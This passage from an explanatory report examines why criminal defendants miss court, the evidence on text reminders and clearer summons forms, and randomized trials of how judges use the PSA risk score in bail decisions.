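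One of them, Jack, was staying at a shelter that dropped residents at a library each day and would not guarantee his bed if he left before 2:30 p.m. He phoned and emailed pretrial services, got no reply, and believed his message would reschedule the hearing. He knew about his court date and chose not to attend, but he wasn't trying to escape prosecution. Of the whole group, 28% said attending would have put their income, food or shelter at risk.

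These surveys probably understate deliberate evasion. People jailed for missing court have a reason not to admit they did it on purpose, and those who are best at evading the police aren't in jail to be interviewed. Court records, which don't depend on defendants' honesty, also suggest that long-term evasion is rare. In the 2009 felony figures, 3% of released defendants were still missing after a year. Nobody has counted flight directly, but Gouldin and Currin both treat it as a small part of non-appearance.

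Housing also matters. Currin describes a San Francisco study of 3,699 cases in a supervision programme for people with high needs or a high risk of missing court. People in shelters or on the street were nearly 1.5 times as likely to miss a hearing as those with more settled housing, and housing was the strongest predictor of absence. Interview answers about housing did not improve the PSA developers' forecasts. The two findings may both be right, because housing can matter a great deal in a group where many people are homeless but add little to forecasts for a general population.

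### Police officers, victims and lawyers miss court too

A criminal hearing often needs witnesses and lawyers as well as the defendant. In APPR's *Showing Up for Court*, law professor Megan Stevenson says she noticed how often these other people were missing while reading Philadelphia clerks' notes to measure defendants' absences for a study of cash bail. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (Graef, Mayson and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, reports that an essential witness or private lawyer missed at least one hearing in 53% of the city's cases between 2010 and 2020, compared with 19% for defendants.

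Those two figures exaggerate the difference between individuals, because a case may need several witnesses but has only one defendant. In slides from the same research, hosted by the National Academies, the rate for each type of participant covers only cases that involved one. Even so, police officers, victims, other witnesses and private lawyers each missed court more often than defendants. Prison Policy Initiative's *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?* puts the rate for police officers called to testify at nearly double that for defendants.

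Some of these absences are deliberate. Graef and colleagues suggest that many victims are in effect choosing not to take part in the prosecution. But police officers and lawyers also miss hearings, even though attending is part of their job and they have no charges to flee, so people miss court for many reasons besides evasion. Defendants can be arrested for missing court, which may lower their rate of absence.

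Other people's absences can also add to a defendant's record. When a judge postpones a hearing because an officer hasn't come, the defendant has to come back another day. If a defendant has a 5% chance of missing each hearing, two postponements that take a case from three hearings to five raise the chance of missing at least one from 14% to 23%. Missing one of the extra hearings adds points to the defendant's score. Graef and colleagues' slides show that cases are twice as likely to be dismissed when officers, victims or other witnesses are absent, but a dismissal does not remove the defendant's own absence from the score.

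### A clearer form and text messages in New York

If people miss court because they forget or never noticed the date, better information should help some of them attend. New York City was a good place to test this because its police give people a paper summons for minor offences, such as disorderly conduct or carrying an open drink. People go home with the summons and must come to court 60 to 90 days later, but about 40% did not appear.

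The old summons had space for the person's height and hair colour but put the court date near the bottom, and it mentioned the arrest warrant only on the back. For *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah worked with the city on a new version that put the date and place at the top and a bold warning about the warrant on the front.

Police officers carried one pad of forms at a time and switched to the new form on different dates in 2016, usually when the old pad ran out. Fishbane and colleagues compared the last people to get an old form from each officer with the first people to get a new one. The two groups looked alike except for a small difference in gender. The new form cut the rate of missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from 47% to about 41%.

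A second study tested text messages on the 23,243 people who had given the officer a mobile number, about 11% of defendants. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no messages or one of three kinds. Messages of every kind arrived seven days, three days and one day before the hearing.

| Messages | Missed court |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37.9% |
| Date, place and a prompt to plan the trip | 31.9% |
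| Date, place and a warning about the warrant | 29.0% |
| A mix of the two | 28.0% |

Messages that didn't mention a warrant cut absences by 6 percentage points, and messages that warned of one cut them by about 3 points more. Fishbane and colleagues take the extra reduction as a sign that many people don't know the consequences of missing court, though the warning may also have persuaded some people who remembered the date and were thinking of skipping it. Nearly four in five absences happened despite the messages, and the trial cannot show how many of those were deliberate.

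Fishbane and colleagues also asked why courts had been slow to try such cheap measures. In an online experiment with 301 people, 43% preferred reminders or clearer forms to harsher penalties for missed court dates, compared with 65% for other lapses such as missed doctor's appointments and unpaid bills. Participants also rated missed court dates as more intentional than the other lapses. Among 145 criminal justice professionals, more than half of them prosecutors, 89% preferred reminders or clearer forms.

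### Reminders in Santa Clara County and elsewhere

The people in the New York trial faced minor charges, and their cases involved no bail decision. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, 2023) tested text messages on 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, more than a third of whom faced felony charges. They randomly chose about half to receive reminders seven, three and one days before court, the same schedule as in New York.

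| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed over a missed date, with no new charge | 6.2% | 4.8% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the estimate for jail is imprecise. The true reduction could be as small as 0.2 percentage points or as large as 2.5. The messages cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. At the measured rate, the county would have to text about 70 clients to keep one person out of jail, at a cost of roughly $43, not counting the cost of building the system.

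Earlier trials gave mixed results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list work by Emanuel and Ho, by Owens and Sloan, by Chivers and Barnes, and by a team that included Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped build the PSA. Some of the trials counted missed hearings and others counted warrants:

| Trial | People | Rate without texts | Change with texts | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
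| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 points | Yes |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 23,243 | 37.9% | −8.0 points | Yes |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 points | No |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 points | Yes |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 points | No |
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 points | No |

The one unfavourable result comes from the smallest trial. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with effects from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 7, so it doesn't contradict the other results. The evidence that reminders reduce jailing is weaker, because Emanuel and Ho found no significant effect on jail bookings even though their reminders brought many more people to court.

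Phone call and postcard reminders also tend to work. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) cites a review in which reminders improved attendance in 11 of 12 studies and cut missed dates by 11% to 61%. The effects were larger for misdemeanours and traffic violations, so a court may not get New York's results with felony defendants.

### Help with transport

The trial evidence on free travel to court is discouraging so far, even though many people report trouble getting there. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?* (Spohn, 2023) cites a pilot randomised trial of transport subsidies by Brough, Freedman and colleagues among studies of measures that did not substantially reduce pretrial failure. The other measures include electronic monitoring, drug testing and supervision.

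A pilot of free travel could easily miss a real benefit. In the Pew poll, only 8% of people who had missed court gave the lack of a ride as the main reason. If free travel brought all of them to court and changed nothing else, a county where 20% of defendants miss a date would see the rate fall to 18.4%. A trial would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. A trial limited to people who say they have no way to get to court could be much smaller, and would better test whether a ride helps those who need one.

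Some penalties for missing court make it harder to get there. R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively* reports that North Carolina suspended more than 800,000 driving licences over missed court dates in 2018. In Lake County, several people said a suspended or missing licence was one reason they didn't get to court.

### Old data and "zombie predictions"

Any measure that gets more people to court also makes older risk estimates too high. The PSA was developed using cases from 2001 to 2011, and by 2020 nearly half of US counties had adopted or were planning some form of reminder. If reminders prevented 15% of absences, roughly their effect over the whole Santa Clara trial, about 30% of people who score 5 would miss court, but a judge using the old figure would still expect 35%.

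Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), call such forecasts "zombie predictions", because they bring back outcomes from a bail system that no longer exists. They argue that tools built on data from before recent reforms will systematically overstate risk, and compare the PSA's development data with rates from a later validation:

| FTA score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
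| Missed court, development data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| Missed court, later validation | 12% | 16% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 30% |

The gap between projected and actual missed court dates is wider in Colorado. The developers of that state's tool projected that 49% of people in its highest risk category would miss court, but in Denver 20% did in 2013 and 23% in 2014.

These comparisons fit the theory but don't establish it, because the places differ as well as the dates. Colorado's main bail reform became law in May 2013, so some of that year's Denver cases came before it. Denver also put 23% of its defendants in the highest category that year, while the developers had expected 8%. A category that much larger than expected will probably include some less risky people, even without a change in bail law.

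Missed-court rates from old data can also be too low, as they were in the development data for people who scored 5 in Montana and the two New Mexico districts. New procedures can raise the rates as well as lower them, and the extra hearings in Bernalillo County probably raised them. Koepke and Robinson make a stronger case for their remedy, which is to use recent local data and keep comparing forecasts with outcomes. They don't object to prediction if courts maintain it this way.

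Even with new local rates, the PSA would count past absences the same way whether or not the court had sent reminders. Someone who missed a date last year, when the court sent no reminders, gets the same two points as someone who missed one after three text messages, though the second absence is probably a worse sign.

### High risk does not mean most likely to benefit

To prevent absences, a court needs to know which defendants would attend if helped but miss court otherwise. For any group of defendants, let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the share who would miss court without help and *r*<sub>1</sub> the share who would miss it with help. The benefit of helping the group is *r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>. A risk score predicts who is likely to be absent, so it estimates at best one of these rates and cannot give the difference.

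In this made-up county, the people with high scores often have no phone or are actively avoiding the court, so text messages do little for them:

| Score | Miss court without texts | Miss court with texts | Absences prevented per 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50% | 47% | 3 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| Low | 8% | 6% | 2 |

If the county could text only 100 people and chose those with the highest scores, it would prevent 3 absences instead of 10.

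Real defendants may follow the opposite pattern. In New York, people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods missed court most often, and the text messages reduced their rate of missed court dates by 12.5 points, compared with 6.4 for everyone else. Fishbane and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it compared neighbourhoods, not risk scores. To learn who benefits at each score, researchers would have to randomly assign help among people with that score. The PSA's points do not come from such a trial.

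Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Bail Project's work in Kentucky, made a similar point from experience, telling The Intercept (2020) that homeless clients whom the state's tool rated high risk came back to court when her organisation helped them, and that "the algorithm wouldn't tell you that". According to the article, the tool penalised people without a permanent address, which doesn't match the PSA that Kentucky had adopted. Her observation about help doesn't depend on that detail, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many of her clients would have come back without help.

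### Should courts use scores to decide whom to help?

Some researchers would use the scores only to decide whom to offer support, as Zottola and colleagues advised Pennington County. A mistake then does much less harm, since someone who would have attended anyway gets an unnecessary offer of a ride instead of a stricter release condition. Using scores to ration help is most justified when the help is expensive. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention California counties that pair defendants with case managers who work on housing and drug problems, and few counties could afford that for everyone.

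Text messages are so cheap that a court would save little by sending them only to people with high risk scores. In the New Mexico data, limiting reminders to people who scored 5 or 6 would leave out 9,157 of the 10,871 defendants, including two-thirds of those who missed court. Texting those 9,157 people as well would cost about $5,500, at 60 cents each. If the messages prevented 15% of absences at every score, about 270 more people would miss no hearings, at a cost of about $20 for each of them. That cost would be higher if the districts already sent reminders.

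Text reminder programmes reach many more people when enrolment is automatic. Currin reports that the number of reminders in Colorado rose from 56,000 to 224,000 when the state began enrolling defendants automatically instead of asking them to sign up. Texts still miss people whose phone number the court doesn't have, who made up about a third of the public defender's clients with upcoming court dates in Santa Clara County. These people may need a letter, a visit or a message through a shelter.

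A risk score is a poor guide to which kind of more expensive help a person needs. The PSA's FTA scale doesn't show whether someone needs a childminder or a bus pass. Staff could ask people what they need. People might not always answer candidly, but they have less reason to hide a need for a lift than a plan to leave town.

Replies to reminders can also show who may need more attention. The Santa Clara messages asked people to confirm that they would attend, and 51% confirmed. Of those, 2.9% had a warrant after their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not confirm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues caution that confirming may have made people more likely to attend, or that reliable people may have been more likely to reply. The explanation matters less for deciding whom to phone the day before a hearing, and staff could draw up that list without criminal records. The trial did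 not test whether those calls would bring more people to court.

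## What judges do with the scores

A score affects who goes to jail only by changing judges' decisions, and those changes help only when they correct mistakes judges would otherwise make. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by comparing judges' past decisions with a statistical model's forecasts. They have also run randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah, showing judges the PSA for some defendants and withholding it for others.

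### Nobody learns what jailed people would have done

Comparing a judge with a model is hard because of selective labels, the lack of any outcome for people who stayed in jail.

Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and 10 of the 70 released people miss court. A model would jail 20 of the same people and 10 whom the judge released. Of those 10, 4 missed court, so jailing them would have prevented 4 absences. But the model would also have released 10 people the judge jailed, and any number of them might have missed court. The total under the model could be anywhere from 6 to 16 absences, compared with the judge's 10.

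A common shortcut is to assume that those 10 would have behaved like released people with similar records. But judges see things that aren't in the data, such as a defendant saying in court that he won't come back. If judges jail people partly for reasons like that, jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with the same record, and the shortcut makes the model look better than it is.

Judges may also care about more than attendance. A judge who releases a risky defendant because she is her children's only carer hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. *Man and machine* calls this the "omitted payoff" problem.

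### How lenient and strict judges help

In many courts, which judge hears a case depends on who is working that day. This assignment is nearly random, or "quasi-random," so lenient and strict judges in the same courtroom see similar defendants. Researchers can use quasi-random assignment to learn about the people whom the strict judges jail.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 91 miss court. If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient one would jail plus 200 more, those 200 people account for the 44 additional absences under the lenient judge, so about 22% of them would miss court if released.

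Researchers can then ask whether the strict judge picked the right 200. They start with the lenient judge's 900 releases, whose outcomes are all on record, so they don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. They then pretend to jail the 200 with the highest predicted risk. If 70 of those people missed court, the strict judge prevented 44 absences with jail places that could have prevented 70.

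This works only for people whom lenient judges release, so it gives no information about the 100 whom both judges would jail. It could also mislead if lenient judges are unusually good at spotting the riskiest people.

### A trained model against New York City's judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this method to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on facts such as the current charge and criminal record, but not race, and tested the model on cases left out of the training data.

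New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so the model predicted that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues call missed court dates "crime" for convenience, so the reductions in "crime" in their main results are reductions in missed court dates.

The model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The forecast was about six points too high, but the group it ranked riskiest did have a very high risk. Even so, about 44% of those released came to every hearing.

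Kleinberg and colleagues then divided judges into fifths by leniency, to see whom the stricter ones jailed. The second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The rest were people with lower predicted risk. The table compares stricter judges with the most lenient fifth:

| | Increase in share jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
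| --- | --- | --- |
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same fall | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same increase | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

These figures rely on people whom lenient judges released. To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues also needed outcomes for people whom the judges had jailed, so they filled in those outcomes using similar defendants who were released. In that simulation, the city could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.8% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. These estimates depend on the filled-in outcomes, although the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges know that isn't in the data.

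A model that is wrong about so many individuals can still produce such large gains because judges also make mistakes. If many of the people judges jail are in the middle and bottom of the risk range, even a mediocre ranking can do much better than they do.

A second model was trained to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in order of how likely the model predicted judges were to release them worked much better than the judges' actual choices. So when judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or the defendant's appearance, they seem to have made their decisions less accurate overall. According to *Man and machine*, judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to be too strict with low-risk people accused of serious ones. The PSA's FTA score ignores the current charge,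 so it could in principle correct that habit.

In the simulation, following the model could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail, and Kleinberg and colleagues found similar patterns among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties. But the simulation only estimates what could happen if courts always followed the model. New York's judges influenced detention mainly by setting bail, so someone might be in jail because the judge misjudged what they could pay, not how likely they were to miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether this could explain their results and still concluded that the judges were misjudging risk.

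### How many judges make systematic mistakes?

An average can hide large differences between judges. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) uses the same records to examine the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. At least five of the 25 made systematic mistakes about the risk of a missed court date.

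Rambachan and Ludwig called a judge's decisions mistaken only if no private information and no threshold for jail could explain them. They let the threshold vary between some groups, such as younger and older defendants.

For example, suppose that 40% of the young, high-risk defendants a judge releases miss court, while at most 25% of the young, low-risk defendants she jails would have. If she jailed everyone above some threshold of risk, the average risk would be below that threshold among the people she released and above it among the people she jailed. No threshold can be both at least 40% and at most 25%, so she cannot be following such a rule.

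The 25% limit is calculated from the results of more lenient judges. Suppose that, for every 100 low-risk defendants, the most lenient judges jail 4 and release 96, of whom 6 miss court. Even if all 4 jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be 10. If the stricter judge jails 20 of every 100 similar defendants, and 5 of those she releases miss court, then at most 5 of the 20 she jails, or 25%, would have missed it.

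The 20% figure is a minimum. The test catches only decisions that nothing on the permitted list can explain, so judges who passed may also be making mistakes. The judges who failed typically treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

The result depends on what the test allows to affect a judge's preferences. Different versions allowed nothing about the defendant, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. Everything else could matter to the judge only as a clue to whether the defendant would come to court. If a judge is lenient with married defendants out of concern for their families, and married defendants miss court more often, the test could count a deliberate choice as a forecasting mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their finding as a joint test of the judges' forecasts and this assumption about preferences. The test also requires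 quasi-random assignment, which they checked.

They then simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well as those judges under a range of views about how harmful jail and missed court dates are. *Man and machine* reports that in related work that replaced all the judges, whether the rule did better depended on how one weighs the two harms. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the city's current judges may do better or worse than those studied.

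### The Dane County trial

A court can avoid much of this guesswork by running an experiment, as Dane County, Wisconsin, did from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. At the first hearing there, a court officer called a commissioner decides whether to release someone on a signature bond, a promise to return, or to require cash bail. During the experiment, clerks calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the commissioner a printout of it only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout contained the three scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from the county's Decision Making Framework.

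The PSA could influence difficult decisions. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases. The commissioner called it "a close call", said he would go along with the PSA, and released the man on a signature bond.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published results for 1,891 people from the trial's first year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later compared the decisions with the recommendations:

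| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Judges who saw the PSA departed from its recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Judges who did not see it made decisions that differed from its recommendation in 30% of cases, so seeing the PSA reduced disagreement by less than six percentage points. With the PSA, judges less often gave a signature bond when it recommended cash bail, and less often set cash bail when it recommended a signature bond. These two changes offset each other, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed.

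When judges did not see the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendations in 70% of cases, but about 57% would have matched by chance, given how often judges imposed cash bail and how often the PSA recommended it.

Neither missed court dates nor new arrests changed noticeably. The data on missed court dates should be read with some caution, because the first paper reports a rate of 29.4% and the second, using updated data, reports 18% for the same 1,891 people. Imai and colleagues also found evidence, which they described as only suggestive, that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

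The complete trial had similar results. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. The PSA had no significant effect on missed court dates, time in jail or measures of racial fairness. The rates of new arrest were 28% with the PSA and 27% without it. Before these results were available, the county planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

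Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the FTA score did not separate people well in Dane County, where rates of missed court were surprisingly similar from one score to the next. The second is that cash bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would do something unwanted on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail.

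If that estimate is right, even a tool that strongly influenced decisions could have achieved little. At a new-arrest score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 people from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 changed their behaviour, the county would prevent less than one unwanted outcome per 100 people.

### Who made more errors: the judge, the PSA, or both together?

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the first-year cases to compare the errors of judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They counted a decision as an error if someone got a signature bond and then missed court, or got cash bail but would have come to court on a signature bond. They repeated the analysis for new arrests and for new arrests for violent crimes.

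The trial can't show how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This selective labels problem prevents anyone from calculating an overall error rate, but the trial can still show how the PSA changed that rate. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so both should contain the same share of people who would attend court on a signature bond. If judges give signature bonds to one percentage point fewer of these people when they have the PSA, they must be giving unnecessary cash bail to one point more.

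The counts published by Imai and colleagues give these changes, in percentage points, when judges saw the PSA:

| Change in errors | Missed court | New arrest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, followed by the outcome | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| All errors (rounded) | +0.8 | −1.7 |

Chance alone could easily produce either total. By a rough calculation, the true change could be about seven points higher or lower than either one, so these counts cannot rule out a useful improvement or a harmful effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant difference for either outcome. They describe their estimates as relatively precise.

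In the trial, the PSA alone never decided a defendant's bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still work out most of what would have happened if it had, because they had the PSA's recommendation for every defendant. The main gap was the 7% to 9% of cases in which the judge set cash bail but the PSA recommended a signature bond. For those cases, the researchers considered every possible outcome and calculated a range.

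For missed court dates, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than judges imposed. The paper's introduction also reports that the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher, but the detailed results don't support that. They favour judges only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a missed date. With equal weights, the comparison is inconclusive.

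For new arrests, following the PSA alone would again have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. Its overall error rate was not clearly different from the judges', except for non-white defendants, for whom it was higher. For new arrests for violent crimes, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judges'.

The PSA did worse partly because it was harsher. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while judges imposed it on about 25%. The recommendation also combined all three scores with county policy. If it recommended cash bail because of a risk of violence and the person then came to court, the FTA comparison counts that as an error. These results therefore test Dane County's whole recommendation system better than they test the FTA score.

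Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best systems, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judges and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The instructions called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" but didn't define that, so the result may reflect the threshold it used more than its ability to rank defendants.

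### A second trial in Utah

In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the PSA in four counties there, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges made the first bail decision online from written files, with no hearing and no lawyers. They saw the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also saw the PSA.

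Judges released 24% of people without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 18% when they did not, a statistically significant difference. Judges who saw the PSA still often departed from its recommendation. In 46% of all cases where they saw it, the PSA recommended release without cash bail but the judge set cash bail. The figure was 53% in cases where judges did not see the PSA.

*Man and machine*, which appeared a few months before the Utah paper, concluded that such tools had "at most modest" effects on decisions. The change in Utah was also small, at under six percentage points, but it increased the number of people released without cash bail by nearly a third. The score may have had more effect in Utah because there was no hearing. A judge there had little besides a police account to weigh against the score, while a Dane County commissioner heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

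Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on what one counts as an improvement. The more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed cash bail itself to be, the more often their analysis favoured showing judges the PSA. They also argue that a risk score is the wrong guide to setting bail because it does not show what difference the decision would make, which also makes it a poor guide to whom to help. Cash bail could even cause some people to miss court. Their alternative, a "triage score", would estimate a defendant's behaviour under each possible decision. They set out the mathematics for evaluating decisions this way but have not built such a score for courts to use.

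### Why the findings differ

The New York studies suggest that a model could greatly improve on judges, while the Dane County trial found no benefit. Both findings can be right because the studies tested different things.

The New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases. The PSA uses the same points everywhere, and in Dane County its FTA score barely separated people who missed court from people who attended. Local fit may explain the difference more than complexity does. Jung and colleagues' two-factor scale was even simpler than the PSA, but it nearly matched a random forest in the city whose data they used to build it.

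Kleinberg and colleagues also kept the number of people in jail the same and changed only who was jailed. The Dane County comparison between judges and the PSA alone changed the number too, because following the PSA's recommendations would have meant far more cash bail than judges imposed. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more errors if the county sets its cutoff too low. The Dane County results don't show how the PSA would have done if it had recommended cash bail as rarely as judges imposed it.

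Whether to use the PSA also depends on the local judges. Someone who considers unnecessary cash bail a very serious error would object to replacing judges with the PSA in Dane County, where it was harsher than they were, but in Utah would have reason to want judges to see its scores.

Finally, the New York simulations assume that judges always follow the scores. In both trials, judges could ignore the PSA and often did, so even a score that ranked defendants very accurately might have had only a small effect.

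### After courts adopt a tool

Most studies of adoption compare courts before and after a tool was introduced, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. *Man and machine* summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with lower rates of incarceration. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower, which would reduce a rate of 40% to about 30%. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis covered sentencing as well as pretrial decisions.

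Kentucky judges responded unevenly to HB 463, a 2011 law that made risk assessment part of the state's bail decisions. The law came two years before the PSA existed. Megan Stevenson's study of it, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), found that before the law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be detained than those in cities and suburbs. Afterwards the gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly to the law. If racial groups live in different parts of a state, an uneven response could widen or narrow racial gaps even when each judge treats everyone with the same score alike.

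When Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing, judges changed their sentences, but *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that they relied on the tool less over time. This counts against the common worry that judges will defer to a score without thinking, at least for the tools studied so far.

Ignoring a recommendation is sensible if the judge has useful information that the tool lacks. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, according to *Man and machine*. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one was a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct.

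An out-of-state address is a traditional sign of flight risk, so those judges may have been guarding against people leaving for good. Flight is so rare that it would barely affect a broad measure of misconduct. But jailing everyone from out of state would also detain many people who would have returned for their hearings.

Overrides can also introduce bias that the score leaves out. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Departures related to age, employment and marital status tended to make sentences more lenient. These were sentencing decisions, in which judges properly consider more than risk, so bail overrides may follow a different pattern. A 2024 review of 21 articles, also summarised in *Man and machine*, found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently,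 but also found that few of the studies were of high quality.

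## Weighing a missed hearing against time in jail

In Dane County, whether the judges or the PSA made the worse mistakes depended on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed court date. Any court that jails people because they might miss a hearing makes a similar comparison, even if nobody puts numbers on it.

### The threshold for detention

Let *D* be the cost of jailing one person until the case ends, including the harm to that person. Let *F* be the cost if the person goes free and misses court, counting every hearing they would miss. If the probability of missing court is *p*, jail costs *D* for certain and release costs *pF* on average. Jail is the better choice only if *pF* is greater than *D*, which means:

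*p* > *D*/*F*

The threshold is 25% if missing court is four times as bad as the jail stay, and 50% if it is twice as bad. If the jail stay is worse than the missed hearing, *D*/*F* is above 1 and no probability is high enough. Even a perfect score, which identified exactly the people who would miss court, could not justify jailing them. A higher AUC would then be useful for deciding whom to help, but not for deciding whom to detain.

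The formula slightly favours jail because it assumes that everyone in jail gets to court. *Missing In Actions*, a report for the National Center for State Courts (Wirkus, Makowske and Zarnow, 2025), cites a finding that transport delays made one in four people jailed in New York City miss their hearings or arrive late.

### Comparing jail with a reminder

Courts can do more than choose between jail and nothing. If a reminder cuts the risk of a missed date by a share *r*, the remaining risk is *p*(1 − *r*), and the extra benefit of jail is at most:

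*p*(1 − *r*)*F*

Among the New Mexico defendants who scored 6, *p* was 0.515. For *r*, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Preventable Missed Court Hearings Cost Virginia More Than $3 Million Per Year* (2026) gives a range of 20% to 40% for well-designed text messages, while the Santa Clara trial found about 15% over the whole case. If *r* is 0.25, for illustration, jail prevents 0.515 × 0.75 = 0.39 people from missing court for each person jailed.

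If the county jailed 100 people with that score, about 48 would have come to every hearing without a reminder, and 13 more would have come with one. The other 39 would have missed at least one hearing even with a reminder. To justify jailing all 100, missing court would have to be at least about 2.6 times as bad as the jail stay.

Nobody knows whether *r* is 0.25 for people with the highest scores. Even if reminders had no effect on them, missing court would still have to be 1.9 times as bad as the jail stay to justify detention. Most of the argument therefore depends on the sizes of *D* and *F*.

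### What jail does to people

The near-random assignment of judges, which researchers have used to study judges' mistakes, also helps them measure the effects of detention. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared similar defendants who happened to get strict or lenient bail judges. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, summarise the final results, from more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami:

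| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Found guilty | +14 |
| In formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 |
| Missed court | −15.6 |
| Rearrested before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Rearrested after the case ended | +12.1 |

Detention raised convictions mainly by producing more guilty pleas. Someone who has already spent weeks in jail can often plead guilty, be sentenced to time served and go home the same day. Dobbie and colleagues think the resulting criminal record makes it harder to find work, which may explain the later arrests. The two effects on crime roughly offset each other, and the researchers detected no net change.

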